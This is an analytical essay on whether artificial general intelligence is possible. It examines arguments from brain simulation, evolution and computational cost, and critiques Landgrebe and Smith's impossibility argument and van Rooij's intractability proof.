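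Both formulas apply only while we judge that AGI doesn't exist. Agüera y Arcas thinks it arrived with the first large language models. Sloan (2026), in *Winter Garden*, imagines taking a laptop connected to the models of 2026 back to the OpenAI researchers who had just published their paper on an early language model, shortly before many of them left to found Anthropic. He has no doubt that they would call it AGI. If the models of 2026 are AGI, that year isn't another failed trial, and the probability that AGI is possible is 1. But Davidson's definition requires a machine, or a collection of them, to do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human and for no more money. Someone using that definition could agree with Sloan about the researchers' reaction and still count 2026 as a failed trial.

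## The human brain as evidence that AGI is possible

Nobody disputes that birds fly or that the Sun runs on fusion. Whether the human brain is the same sort of specimen for AGI depends on an argument that people often compress into one sentence. It has four premises:

1. Humans have general intelligence.
2. That intelligence comes from their brains, which are physical systems.
3. A computer can simulate any physical system as accurately as needed.
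4. An accurate enough simulation of a brain would do cognitive tasks as well as the brain does.

If all four premises are true, a computer could in principle have general intelligence. The first is true under any definition of general intelligence modelled on people, but the other three need defending.

### Can a computer imitate a brain?

Turing (1950), in *Computing machinery and intelligence*, defended the third premise for discrete-state machines, which jump between definite states. His example is a wheel with three positions that clicks round once a second unless a lever stops it. A small table can list what the wheel does next from each position, with the lever on or off. Given enough storage and speed, a computer can imitate the wheel by following this table, and it can imitate any other discrete-state machine with a finite number of states in the same way. This is why Turing called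 digital computers universal.

Turing admitted that the brain isn't a discrete-state machine, and that a small error in measuring the size of one nerve impulse may make a large difference to the next. He replied that a digital computer could still give the right sort of answer, using the example of calculating machines that worked with continuously varying quantities. A digital computer couldn't predict exactly what value such a machine would give for π, but it could choose at random between 3.12, 3.13, 3.14, 3.15 and 3.16, picking 3.14 most often, and a questioner couldn't tell the two apart. Similarly, an AGI has to think as well as people do, but it doesn't have to predict what a particular person will think next.

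Turing also defended the second premise. Some people argued that humans can't be machines because no set of rules tells us what to do in every situation, such as when a traffic light shows red and green together. He agreed about the rules, but replied that laws of nature could still govern our bodies without our consciously following them.

Nor would failing to find these laws show that there aren't any. Turing had written a small program that answered any sixteen-figure number with another, and he defied anyone to work out from the answers what it would do next. (This also counts against optimists, because it means that watching what a system does may not reveal how it works, even when the system is simple.)

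Turing was less sure that known physics covered everything a mind can do. He thought the statistical evidence for telepathy was "overwhelming" and considered it quite a strong objection to his view. That evidence hasn't held up, but he was right to treat the second premise as an empirical claim.

The physicist David Deutsch extended the third premise to physical systems in general. In 1936 Turing and the logician Alonzo Church had each proposed, in effect, that a simple idealised computer, now called a Turing machine, can calculate anything that a person could calculate by following a step-by-step procedure. Brains may not work by following such a procedure. *Quantum theory, the Church-Turing principle and the universal quantum computer* (Deutsch, 1985) turned the proposal into a claim about physics, now known as the Church–Turing–Deutsch principle, which holds that a universal computer can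 perfectly simulate every finite physical system, using only a finite part of its machinery at each step.

A Turing machine can't perfectly simulate a system in classical physics, where quantities vary continuously, because the system has more possible states than there are ways to set up the machine. Deutsch described a quantum computer that he argued could simulate physical systems perfectly. In calculating one whole number from another, his quantum computer can do nothing that a Turing machine can't. An ordinary computer can imitate a quantum one, though usually far too slowly to be useful. So if the principle is true, an ordinary computer with unlimited time and memory could do anything a brain can.

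In his 1985 paper, Deutsch claimed that the principle was consistent with the interactions then known in nature, and he compared its status to that of the conservation of energy. However, neither logic nor the general postulates of quantum theory rule out a physical device that does what no Turing machine can.

In a 2012 essay, which the Oxford Martin School (2012) published in shortened form, he made the bolder claim that AGI "must be possible" because the universality of computation "follows from the known laws of physics". The earlier paper supports the slightly weaker claim that known physics gives us no reason to expect a process that computers can't simulate. That is still a good reason to ask for evidence from anyone who says the brain is an exception.

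### Chalmers's emulation argument

In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) turns this reasoning into a prediction. He argues that the brain is a machine, that we will be able to emulate it within centuries, and that an emulation would be at least as intelligent as an average human. Emulating a brain means simulating its internal processes closely enough to reproduce its approximate patterns of behaviour. Chalmers allows that what he calls defeaters could prevent this, such as a disaster, a lack of interest or a deliberate decision to stop it.

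Chalmers supports the first claim, that the brain is a machine, by pointing out that every other organ appears to be one, meaning a complex system whose parts obey laws. Someone could object that a nonphysical mind affects the brain in ways that no machine could copy. Chalmers is sympathetic to some views on which consciousness isn't physical, but he sees little evidence for this one, though he doesn't regard the matter as entirely settled.

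Chalmers gives two reasons for the second claim. The first is that a computer can simulate microphysical processes as closely as we like, which shows at most that emulation is possible in principle. The second is that neuroscience and computing keep improving and show no sign of a limit. Only the second reason supports "before long", and it is an extrapolation. In 2010 he said he would be surprised by human-level AI within thirty years, but he put the chance of it before 2100 at somewhat over a half.

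The third claim is nearly true by definition if "intelligent" describes what a system can do. If the emulation behaves as a person would, it can do what a person can.

### Looking for something that computers can't do

The philosopher J. R. Lucas argued in 1961 that no computer can equal the human mind. He relied on Kurt Gödel's 1931 proof that any consistent set of axioms and rules strong enough for ordinary arithmetic leaves some true statement unprovable. A computer that proves theorems works from such a set, so there is a true statement it can't prove. Lucas claimed that a human can see that this statement is true.

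Turing had answered a similar argument eleven years earlier. He wrote that nobody had proved that humans are free of such limits. He added that a person who catches a machine in an error has beaten only that machine, and another machine might have caught the error too.

Lucas's argument also has a gap. It needs a person who can recognise the true but unprovable statement for their own brain, and Lucas can't show that such a person exists. To know that a Gödel statement is true, one has to know that the axioms are consistent. Mathematicians can be fairly confident of that for a short list of axioms. But if a human mind is equivalent to some enormous set of axioms and rules, nobody has seen that set, and people contradict themselves often enough to make its consistency doubtful.

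The physicist Roger Penrose developed the argument further. He accepts that the brain is physical but thinks it uses quantum processes that no algorithm can simulate, so he keeps the second premise and rejects the third. In the Oxford Martin School essay, Deutsch says that he and most researchers in quantum computation don't find quantum processes a plausible source of the brain's special abilities. Chalmers adds that even if Penrose is right, engineers might be able to build a device that uses the same processes. It wouldn't be a computer in the usual sense, but it could still be an AGI.

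John Searle's Chinese room argument, from 1980, is an objection to the fourth premise, or at least to one reading of it. Searle imagines a man who knows no Chinese, alone in a room with a rulebook. People pass in questions written in Chinese. He looks up the shapes in the rulebook, copies out the shapes listed as the reply, and passes them back. To the people outside, his answers look like a native speaker's. Searle concludes that running a program isn't enough for understanding, because the man is running one and still doesn't understand Chinese.

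Many critics reply that the man is only one part of the system and that the whole room understands Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rulebook and work outside the room, and he still wouldn't understand a word. Philosophers haven't settled this. But the thought experiment assumes that the answers are as good as a human's, so it can't show that no machine could give them. It matters for definitions of AGI that require understanding or consciousness, but not for those based on performance.

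A related objection is that a simulation of a thing isn't the thing itself. In The Conversation's *The modern phlogiston*, an engineer and neuroscientist points out that a computer running a model of fire doesn't burst into flames, and that a pilot who flies from Melbourne to London in a simulator is still in Melbourne. He doesn't conclude that AGI is impossible. He wants to use the materials in computer chips to build artificial brain tissue that reproduces the brain's physics, including its electromagnetic fields.

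Simulations keep some properties of the original and lose others. A simulated fire gives off no heat, but a simulated pocket calculator gives real answers. A brain affects the world by sending signals to muscles, and a simulation that produced the right signals could control a voice or a robot arm. So cognitive performance is more like arithmetic than heat. Conscious experience might be more like heat, as Searle argues, in which case a simulated brain could do everything a person does and feel nothing.

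In *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued that people mostly cope with the world without consulting facts and rules, which the AI programs of his day relied on almost entirely. Topper's *Is Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Possible?* (2023) highlights Dreyfus's criticism of Cyc, a project to enter common sense into a computer by hand as millions of separate facts. The more facts such a program has, the longer it takes to find the relevant one, whereas people usually find it easier to recall what they need as they learn more about a situation.

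Topper thinks Dreyfus was right about that approach, and researchers have largely abandoned it. But Dreyfus's objection applies to only one way of programming a computer. As Chalmers notes, Dreyfus could still accept that the brain works mechanically through processes below the level of symbols, as a neural network does, and engineers can build systems that work this way.

Dreyfus also thought that intelligence requires a body and involvement in a situation. Topper can't see why a body's senses should be better than any other source of data. He also finds the requirement unclear, because Dreyfus didn't think an AI in a robot body would meet it. Turing had used Helen Keller, who lost her sight and hearing as a small child, to show that education needs only some means of two-way communication. Her case shows that a mind can develop without sight or hearing, but not that it can develop without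 a body, since she still had one and could feel touch.

### The argument from evolution

A second argument is that evolution produced human intelligence without planning, so engineers, who can plan, should be able to produce it too, and faster.

Turing estimated that sixty people, each working at his own rate of about a thousand digits of program a day, might write a program able to pass for a human in conversation in fifty years if they discarded none of their work. As a faster alternative, he suggested building a simple "child machine" and teaching it. The experimenter would try many versions and keep the ones that learned well, much as natural selection does. But an experimenter who found a weakness might be able to trace its cause and choose a suitable change, whereas evolution depends on random mutations.

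This argument is more ambitious than the one from simulation because it is about how hard intelligence is to produce. That opens it to an objection in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012). Even if human-level intelligence evolved on only one in every 10^1000 planets with life, everyone who ever wondered about it would live on a planet where it had evolved. So the fact that it evolved here doesn't, on its face, show whether it evolved easily or through extreme luck.

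The objection doesn't affect the argument from simulation. One lucky brain is enough to show that brains are possible.

How much the objection weakens the evolutionary argument depends on an unresolved question about probability. Shulman and Bostrom illustrate it with a coin toss. If the coin lands heads, God creates ten people in rooms numbered 1 to 10. If it lands tails, he creates a thousand people in rooms 1 to 1,000. You know this and find that you are in one of the first ten rooms. They ask how likely it is that the coin landed heads.

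- Under the self-sampling assumption, you reason as if you were a random pick from the people who exist. Everyone is in the first ten rooms after heads, but only 1% are after tails, so heads is 100 times as likely.
- The self-indication assumption adds that your existence is itself evidence that many people exist. That makes tails 100 times as likely before you see your room number. Seeing the number cancels this out, so the chances are even.

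If we accept the second assumption, our existence is overwhelming evidence that intelligence evolves fairly often, which restores the evolutionary argument. Many people will find this suspicious because it draws a strong conclusion about biology from almost no biological evidence. Shulman and Bostrom therefore also consider what the history of life shows if we assume only self-sampling.

Some of the evidence comes from other clever animals. Humans and octopuses last shared an ancestor at least 560 million years ago, a tiny wormlike creature with a very primitive nervous system. Octopuses and crows each evolved memory and tool use separately from us. Because we exist, every step towards human intelligence must have happened in our own ancestry, however unlikely it was. Other animals didn't have to repeat any of those steps, so the fact that some did is evidence that the repeated steps aren't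 extremely hard. However, all these animals inherited their nervous systems from the same ancestor, and evolving a nervous system in the first place could have been very unlikely. Getting from a crow's intelligence to a human's could also be hard.

More evidence comes from timing. A hard step in evolution is one that would usually take longer than a planet stays habitable. On the rare planets that complete several hard steps, the steps tend to be spread evenly over the available time. Under this model, the chance that a successful planet completes all n steps within a fraction f of its habitable period is f^n. Earth took about 80% of its period. With seven hard steps, 21% of successful planets would finish that early, a figure Shulman and Bostrom take from Hanson. With twenty, about 1% would. So there were probably only a few hard steps, and the same model implies that at most one has occurred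 since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees.

In the Oxford Martin School essay, Deutsch draws a more optimistic conclusion from chimpanzees. He thinks humans have general intelligence and apes don't, so the information needed to produce it must lie in the relatively few differences between their DNA. AI researchers might therefore lack only a single idea, though it would have to be "one of the best ideas ever". But those differences modify an ape's brain, which took hundreds of millions of years to evolve, and AI researchers don't start with such a brain.

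In a talk summarized by the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, Deutsch called AGI inevitable but very hard. He said there was no sign of it being imminent, and that progress in AI is not progress in AGI.

Rerunning evolution on a computer would take far more computing power than we have. Shulman and Bostrom estimate that about 10^25 neurons are alive in the world's animals at any time. They calculate that simulating a billion years of this neural activity in one year would take between 10^31 and 10^44 calculations per second, though the figures they list give a low end nearer 10^34. Today's fastest supercomputers perform a little over 10^18.

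A clever shortcut could save a lot of computation, because much of what evolution produced, such as immune systems, isn't needed for intelligence. But Shulman and Bostrom say nobody knows whether the saving would be a factor of 10^5, 10^10 or 10^25. So the evolutionary argument gives some reason to think that AGI isn't absurdly difficult, but it doesn't provide a workable method.

### What it would take to copy a brain

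An argument in Dreyfus briefly made Topper doubt AGI, although he ended up rejecting it. A soap bubble settles into the shape with the smallest surface without calculating anything, while a computer may need a lot of work to find the same shape. The brain may be like the bubble. A computer could still simulate the brain's atoms, but there are roughly 10^26 of them, making this hopeless in practice. The brain would then be evidence that AGI is possible in principle, but not that anyone could build it in practice.

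The usual reply is that a simulation can leave out most of the detail. Astronomers, for example, predict the planets' positions very accurately without solving their equations exactly or modelling every rock. The question for the brain is how much detail one can leave out. The table gives figures for three levels of detail from Shulman and Bostrom, multiplied by the brain's roughly 86 billion neurons.

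| Model of each neuron | Calculations per second for one neuron | For a whole human brain |
|---|---:|---:|
| Extremely simple | 1,000 | about 10^14 |
| Electrically realistic | 1.2 million | about 10^17 |
| Realistic, with each neuron divided into many parts | 10^9 to 10^10 | 10^20 to 10^21 |

A supercomputer could handle the first two in terms of raw speed, but not the third. Nobody knows which one is detailed enough.

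Joseph Carlsmith's 2020 report for Open Philanthropy, *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, estimated how much computation would be enough to do what the brain does, whether or not the program copied its neurons. One of his methods starts with the signals that pass through the brain's synapses, the connections between neurons. He estimated 10^13 to 10^15 signals per second and allowed 1 to 100 calculations for each, which gives 10^13 to 10^17 calculations per second.

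Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that 10^15 simple calculations per second would be enough to match the human brain's performance on tasks, and gave less than a 10% chance that it would take more than 10^21. A single high-end AI chip can now do about 10^15 per second. If his estimate is about right, a lack of computing power no longer explains why we don't have AGI. But he was assuming the right software, which he warned might be very hard to create.

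Copying a brain would be one way to get the software, but researchers are far from being able to do it. In 1986, researchers published a nearly complete wiring diagram of the nervous system of *C. elegans*, a worm with 302 neurons. For decades afterwards, nobody could turn it into a simulation that behaved fully like the worm. The diagram shows which neurons connect, but not how strong each connection is or how it changes as the worm learns.

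Fruit flies are the largest animals for which this approach has had much success. In 2024 a collaboration published a map of an adult fly's brain, with about 139,000 neurons and 50 million synapses. Another team used the map to build a simulation with very simple model neurons, and it correctly predicted many of the neurons involved in tasting food and starting to feed. So researchers can learn a lot about some behaviours from a wiring diagram, even with most of the biology left out.

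Researchers have mapped the neural wiring of only small pieces of mammalian brains. In 2025 the MICrONS project published a map of one cubic millimetre of a mouse's visual cortex, containing about 200,000 cells and 523 million synapses. The team had also recorded the activity of many of the same neurons while the mouse watched videos. A human brain is more than a million times larger than this sample.

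Also in 2025, researchers used the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku to simulate an entire mouse cortex, with about 9 million neurons and 26 billion synapses. The simulation shows that computers can handle a detailed model of that size. But no one has mapped all those connections in a real mouse, so the researchers filled them in from general data about cell types and how regions connect. The result is a model of a typical mouse cortex rather than a copy of any mouse's mind.

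These limits may be temporary, but Landgrebe and Smith argue that they are permanent, because nobody could ever obtain the equations that describe a brain or the brain's starting state. If they are right, emulation is impossible in practice, even if the four premises are true and AGI is possible in principle.

AGI might still be achievable by some other method, just as people learned to fly without copying a bird's flapping wings. But the brain is much weaker evidence about other methods, because it shows only that general intelligence can exist in a physical system, not whether people will find another way to produce it.

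## Landgrebe and Smith's argument that AGI is impossible

In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith accept that the brain is a physical system but conclude that nobody will ever build an AGI. Landgrebe trained in medicine and biochemistry and founded a German AI company. Smith is a philosopher at the University at Buffalo who also works on organising scientific data.

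Landgrebe and Smith write that the universe consists of elementary particles, that four physical forces govern how these interact, and that mental events are physical events in the brain, so their argument does not appeal to a soul. They argue that AGI is impossible because nobody can describe a brain mathematically well enough for a computer to reproduce what it does. The second edition (2025) keeps this core argument, and *Why machines will still not rule the world* (Landgrebe and Smith, 2026) defends it against replies based on physics and on AI systems' test scores.

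### The premises

The book's foreword sets out the argument in numbered steps. Slightly simplified, they are:

1. An AGI would need intelligence at least comparable to a human's.
2. The only way to build one is to write software that emulates the human brain and nervous system.
3. To emulate a system, engineers need a mathematical model that predicts its behaviour.
4. Nobody can make such a model of a complex system.
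5. The human brain and nervous system are a complex system.
6. Therefore AGI is impossible.

If the premises are true, the conclusion follows. A computer only executes algorithms, and on this view every algorithm implements a mathematical model, so faster computers wouldn't help without a good enough model.

Landgrebe and Smith use "complex" to describe systems, such as the weather, an economy or a living thing, that constantly exchange energy with their surroundings. The parts of a complex system and the ways they interact change over time, and small differences at the start can become large ones later. A computer chip has billions of parts, but its behaviour follows from explicit rules, so Landgrebe and Smith call it a "logic system" instead. Since animals are complex systems too, they conclude that nobody will build a machine with the general abilities of even a crow.

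In their book, Landgrebe and Smith call a model "adequate" if its errors don't matter for the job it's needed for. So they are claiming that every model of a brain will be too inaccurate to build an AGI from.

Landgrebe and Smith mean "impossible" in a strong sense. They distinguish between what present technology can't do, what the laws of physics forbid, and what mathematics rules out, such as a program that solves the halting problem. They put AGI in the last group and compare it to a perpetual motion machine.

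### Ergodicity and a losing game

The formal part of the 2026 paper is about ergodicity. A process is ergodic if its average over a long time equals its average over many parallel copies. Landgrebe and Smith's example is a bottle of water at rest. Over a long enough time, one molecule would spend equal time in every equal-sized part of the bottle, which matches how evenly all the molecules are spread at any one moment.

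They take an example of a non-ergodic process from Ole Peters, who studies such processes in economics. Each round of a gamble multiplies a player's wealth by 1.5 or 0.6, with equal probability. The average multiplier is 1.05, so the gamble seems to offer 5% growth a round.

Suppose many people each start with $100 and play two rounds. There are four equally likely results: $225, $90, $90 and $36. The average is $110.25, which is growth of 5% a round, but three out of four players have lost money. A typical player wins about as often as they lose, so their wealth is multiplied by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9 every two rounds. That is a factor of √0.9, or about 0.949, per round, a loss of about 5%.

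The gap becomes enormous over time. After 100 rounds, the average wealth is about $13,000, while the median player has 52 cents. Only about one player in seven is ahead, and a few extremely lucky players account for most of the average. Someone who watched a single player for years would never discover that the average was growing.

However, a program of a few lines can simulate this gamble, and the figures above come from simple arithmetic. So a non-ergodic process can still be modelled mathematically. Landgrebe and Smith acknowledge that the example doesn't generalise to real complex systems, which they say lack the recurrent patterns that a model needs. Their argument therefore depends on the claim that those systems lack such patterns, and the gamble gives no evidence for that claim.

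### From the gamble to machine learning

Machine learning usually works by reducing a system's average error on a set of examples. If f(x) is the system's answer to input x, y is the right answer and ℓ is the penalty for the difference between them, training tries to make this quantity small:

(1/n) × [ℓ(f(x₁), y₁) + … + ℓ(f(xₙ), yₙ)]

A low average error on the n examples is good evidence of a low error on new cases only if the new cases come from the same distribution. For instance, a system trained on a bank's loans from prosperous years could predict defaults very well until a recession, when borrowers start defaulting for reasons that barely appear in its data.

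Landgrebe and Smith argue that people and their surroundings keep producing situations that no earlier sample represents, so a system trained on the past is not guaranteed to work in the future. They think this is especially true of conversation. After a few exchanges, a conversation could have gone in more ways than there are stars in the galaxy, and nobody can collect a representative sample of the possibilities.

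Landgrebe and Smith are right that the guarantee fails, and many AI researchers worry about the same problem. But three steps in their argument from that failure to the impossibility of AGI need more support.

One problem is that Landgrebe and Smith move from non-ergodic processes to changing distributions, which aren't the same thing. The odds in the gamble never change, so past rounds are an excellent guide to the next one, even though the process isn't ergodic.

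Landgrebe and Smith also infer that machines cannot adapt to new conditions from the lack of a guarantee that they will. Someone who learned to drive in Ohio has no guarantee of being able to drive in Rome, but most people manage it. Showing that a theorem about unchanging conditions doesn't apply isn't enough to show that machines can't adapt in this way.

The number of possible conversations doesn't show that AGI is impossible either. There are far more possible chess games than stars in the galaxy, yet chess programs play well in positions that have never occurred before. Landgrebe and Smith can answer that life, unlike chess, has no fixed rules. That is a real difference, but it makes the problem how much life's patterns change, not how many cases there are.

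### Replies to mathematics and physics

Some defenders of AGI appeal to the universal approximation theorem. It shows that a large enough neural network of a simple kind can approximate any continuous function as closely as we like over a bounded range of inputs. A continuous function is a rule from inputs to outputs without sudden jumps. They argue that if intelligent behaviour is such a function, some network can produce it.

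Landgrebe and Smith reply that the theorem doesn't show that training will ever find this network. It also assumes a fixed function and a limited range of inputs, while people face an open range of situations in which the right response may change. This is a good reply to anyone who uses the theorem to prove that AGI is achievable. But in their conclusion they also claim that the theorem helps to show that complex systems are out of reach for mathematics. That doesn't follow, because a theorem about fixed functions doesn't show what other mathematics can or can't do.

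They then turn to the Church–Turing–Deutsch principle, which implies that a computer could in principle simulate a brain. They make three replies.

The first is that the principle is an unproven conjecture about physics, and that physicists have good models only of artificial or highly idealised settings. The lack of proof alone is no reason to think the brain is an exception.

Their second reply is stronger. Simulating a brain from the laws of physics would require the right equations, the starting state of roughly 10²⁶ interacting particles, and a description of the environment with which the brain constantly exchanges energy and information. Nobody has this information or any way to measure it.

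But in this reply, Landgrebe and Smith concede that they aren't claiming a complex system's behaviour is uncomputable once its equations and starting state are known. They also say that simulation could be possible in principle even if, as they argue, the models can't be obtained in practice. A perpetual motion machine would be impossible even if we knew the position of every particle in it, so comparing AGI to one overstates their case, which is that AGI can't be achieved in practice.

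The particle count also matters only if intelligence depends on that much detail. Landgrebe and Smith argue that it depends on the whole system, because drugs and disease can impair thinking by disrupting only part of the brain's functioning. This shows that the parts are important, but not that a model has to track every particle. Coffee, for example, changes the state of an enormous number of particles in the brain, yet people can still do arithmetic after drinking it.

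Finally, they say that even an exact simulation of one brain would only reproduce one course of events and couldn't predict an open environment. This is true, but the person whose brain was simulated couldn't predict the environment either. If the simulation controlled a robot or a keyboard and coped as well as that person, it would be an AGI.

### Rapaport's objections

William Rapaport, a computer scientist and philosopher at Smith's university, wrote one of the most detailed replies to the book. In *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, Rapaport (2024) starts with the word "cannot" in the premise about complex systems. It could mean that nobody currently knows how to model them or that modeling them is impossible. The argument depends on the second meaning, but he thinks Landgrebe and Smith support only the first.

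Landgrebe and Smith use the halting problem as an example of mathematical impossibility. Mathematicians prove that no program can solve it by assuming that one exists and deriving a contradiction. The book contains no comparable proof about modelling complex systems. In much of it, they go through known methods one at a time and argue that each fails. Rapaport also quotes several phrases, such as "any existing form of mathematics", that leave room for a future form.

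Landgrebe and Smith anticipate this objection. They say that the necessary mathematical advance would have to be even more far-reaching than the invention of calculus, and that physicists as eminent as Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg concluded that it will never happen. Rapaport replies that our hunter-gatherer ancestors couldn't have imagined calculus either, and that two great physicists can be wrong. Preece's argument against electric light had a similar weakness, since he treated the equipment of 1879 as permanent. Equipment does improve more predictably than mathematics, but Landgrebe and Smith have no law like the conservation of energy to show that the current limits of mathematics will last.

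Rapaport also objects to the premise that an AGI must emulate the human brain. He sees AI as an attempt to find out how much of thinking is computable, by any method that works. In his view, a system only needs to get within the range of human abilities, and it can do so differently from the brain. He compares the book's argument to saying that the only way to reach the Moon is by ladder and that no ladder can be long enough.

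Simon (2023) makes a related point about brains in *Review of Landgrebe and Smith (2022)*. Nobody can predict exactly where a particular hurricane will come ashore weeks from now, but meteorologists can simulate a hurricane that behaves as hurricanes generally do. Similarly, even if nobody can copy a particular person's brain, it may be possible to build something with human-level intelligence. People who hope to live on as software need such a copy, but AGI doesn't require one.

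Rapaport also thinks that Landgrebe and Smith demand too much accuracy. They write that self-driving cars need the kind of reliability a mathematical proof can provide, but human drivers have never had it. All models leave things out, including the ones in our heads, and an animal that tried to take in everything around it couldn't act. So a partial model might be enough for an AGI, and might even be necessary.

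Landgrebe and Smith have replied that their argument does not depend on perfection. They say that nobody has any idea how to emulate the human mind at any level of exactness, or even how a parrot deals with a new situation. When Rapaport asked what turbulence has to do with thinking, they answered that there is a lot of turbulence in the blood vessels supplying the brain's neurons.

The reply about perfection is partly fair, since the book asks only for models adequate to their purpose. But "nobody has any idea how" is a statement about present knowledge, which was Rapaport's first complaint. The point about blood vessels doesn't help much either, because even if a heart surgeon needs to know about turbulent blood flow, it isn't obvious that a theory of chess or grammar has to include it.

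Rapaport thinks that large language models don't understand what they produce, and that statistical learning alone probably won't lead to AGI. He would combine statistical learning with other methods, such as explicit programming of common sense.

### Building without a model

People may be able to build a complex system even if nobody can model it adequately. Rapaport notes that Landgrebe and Smith count steam engines among the systems that we can't fully analyse mathematically, and engineers built those anyway. Landgrebe and Smith also say that there is no mathematical model of how tyres slow a vehicle by friction, but manufacturers can make tyres and test them.

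Evolution is a more important example because it produced human intelligence, the only human-level kind we know of, without a model of anything. Landgrebe and Smith reply that nobody can engineer such a process because nobody can model how evolution works. But machine learning, like evolution, can produce something that works without anyone understanding how. Developers built language models that write good English by setting up a training process that adjusted billions of numbers, without first writing down equations for English.

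Landgrebe and Smith call these systems "implicit models", so they would say that a language model fits their premise after all. But the word "model" is ambiguous in their argument. If a model is a set of equations from which engineers can predict a system's behaviour, then complex systems may well lack one, but computers can run programs that aren't based on one. If every program counts as a model, then computers do run only models, but the claim that no model will be good enough for an AGI is the same as the claim that no program will be, which is what they set out to prove.

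Landgrebe and Smith could defend the broader claim by showing that every possible program has some limit that brains lack. Their survey of existing methods can't establish this, however thorough it is.

### Does the argument prove too much?

Humans also learn from a limited past and act in a world that keeps changing. If those conditions make intelligence impossible for machines, they should make it impossible for humans too, and since humans are intelligent, the argument must contain a mistake.

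Simon (2024), in *Is Intelligence Non-Computational Dynamical Coupling?*, develops this objection by asking what it means to "cope" with a complex system. If it means doing as well as someone with an adequate model of the system, people don't cope. They can't predict whether it will rain on their street at 3 p.m. a month from now, so they pack both an umbrella and suntan lotion. Most investors also fail to beat the stock market.

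Coping could also mean getting by as well as people do, with rules of thumb and rough guesses. But computers can use rules of thumb too. Simon grants, for the sake of argument, that nobody can adequately model the most complex systems, but he finds no reason to think that an AGI would have to.

Approximations can also be very accurate. Physicists have no general formula for the motion of three or more bodies under gravity, and such systems can be chaotic. Yet NASA deliberately crashed a spacecraft into an asteroid about 160 metres across and 7 million miles away, and changed its path. Simon admits that this success doesn't carry over to systems like the weather, which are more open and changeable than a few bodies in space.

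Landgrebe and Smith briefly answer the charge that their argument proves too much. They say that the human brain can respond suitably to non-ergodic processes "without any preparation", and that this is what they mean by intelligence. This restates their claim that humans can do something machines can't, but it doesn't explain how a physical brain with a limited past does it, or why a computer couldn't use the same means.

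The phrase "without any preparation" is also doubtful. A person brings to a new situation years of experience and a brain shaped by hundreds of millions of years of evolution, which is a great deal of preparation even if none of it was for that particular situation.

Their fuller answer is that humans cope because they are complex systems that evolved among other complex systems, while a computer is and always will be a logic system. This could be true, and it would explain why the argument applies to machines and not to us. But it also requires the premise that only a complex system can deal well with complex systems, which Simon thinks deserves consideration but isn't obvious.

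He also doubts that computers lack the relevant features. While a neural network is training, its internal settings keep changing, and it can get stuck in one region of the possible settings and never explore the rest, which makes the process non-ergodic. Landgrebe and Smith have rejected a similar suggestion about simple simulated worlds, arguing that a program can imitate some of a complex system's output without being a complex system itself. But their own definition of AGI includes a machine that copes with the world's problems about as well as humans do, so a program that could imitate coping that well would meet the definition.

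Landgrebe and Smith also think nobody could ever collect training data for practical intelligence, which operates below consciousness and guides much of what people do, often in ways they can't put into words. This is a reasonable objection to training a system only on text, because people can't write down what they don't know they are doing. It is weaker against a robot that learns by trial and error, because the robot generates its own data with each attempt.

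## The claimed proof that AGI cannot be learned from data

Landgrebe and Smith doubt that anyone could collect the data needed to train an AGI. Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) make the stronger claim that even perfect data wouldn't be enough. Their paper, *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, presents what they call a formal proof that creating a system with human-like or human-level cognition is intractable. Iris van Rooij is a cognitive scientist at Radboud University in the Netherlands, and her co-authors include computer scientists.

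Van Rooij's group accepts that human cognition is, or can be understood as, a form of computation, so they allow that AGI is possible in principle and deny only that anyone can achieve it in practice. Rapaport complained that Landgrebe and Smith mostly examined known methods one at a time. Van Rooij's group claims to cover every possible learning method, including those nobody has invented yet.

### An engineer with every advantage

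The proof concerns an imaginary engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who wants to build an AGI by machine learning. She can draw error-free, unbiased examples of what humans do in different situations, whereas real engineers often train their systems on data scraped from the internet, with much of the context missing. She can also use any learning method at no cost. A suitable program is also guaranteed to exist, so she only has to find it.

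To state the problem mathematically, they describe everything in binary digits:

- A situation s is a string of n digits, so n measures how complicated situations can be.
- B is the set of all possible behaviours, and B_s is the smaller set that humans might display in situation s.
- D is the distribution of situations and behaviours from which Ingenia draws examples.
- K is the maximum length of the program, in bits. It represents the memory Ingenia has available.

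The task is to find a program A, no longer than K, that satisfies this condition:

Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n)

The left side is the probability that the program does something a human might do in a randomly drawn situation. The fraction on the right is the probability of doing this by picking a behaviour at random, and ε(n) is the margin by which the program has to beat random picking. Ingenia's method only has to find such a program with a probability of at least δ(n).

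Both ε and δ can be very small, as long as they are "non-negligible". This means that for some fixed power d, they are at least 1/n^d once n is large enough. If n is 100, 1/n² is one in 10,000, while 1/2^n is about one in 10³⁰. A quantity that shrinks as fast as 1/2^n is negligible.

Suppose there are 1,024 possible behaviours and humans might display 10 of them in each situation. Picking at random succeeds about 0.98% of the time. If Ingenia's program has to beat chance by one in 10,000, it must succeed about 0.99% of the time. Nobody would call that an AGI, which is why the group thinks their result is so strong. If building even this program is intractable, building a convincing imitation of a human must be too.

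### How the proof works

The proof is a reduction, which uses a method for solving one problem to solve another. Multiplication, for example, reduces to squaring, because ab = ((a + b)² − a² − b²)/2. Anyone with a fast way to square numbers can multiply them almost as fast, so squaring can't be much easier than multiplying. Similarly, if a fast method for Ingenia's problem would also solve a problem known to be intractable, no such method exists.

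The known problem is called Perfect-vs-Chance. Someone supplies random strings of n digits, each labelled 0 or 1, along with a size limit k, and promises that one of two things is true:

- **Perfect:** some efficient program of at most k bits gives the right label every time.
- **Chance:** no program of at most k bits, however slow, is right more often than 1/2 + 1/2^(n^(1−c)), where c is a constant between 0 and 1.

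When c is 1/2, the best possible advantage over guessing in the "chance" case is about 0.1% for n = 100 and less than one in 10³⁰ for n = 10,000.

When the labels look random, telling these cases apart means ruling out a hidden pattern, and the only obvious way to do that is to try every short program. With a limit of 1,000 bits, there are more than 10³⁰¹ of them. Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that Perfect-vs-Chance is NP-hard, which roughly means that a fast method for it would give a fast method for every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly. Almost all experts believe that no such method exists, but nobody has proved this. Van Rooij's theorem therefore depends on this unproven assumption, as do most results of this kind.

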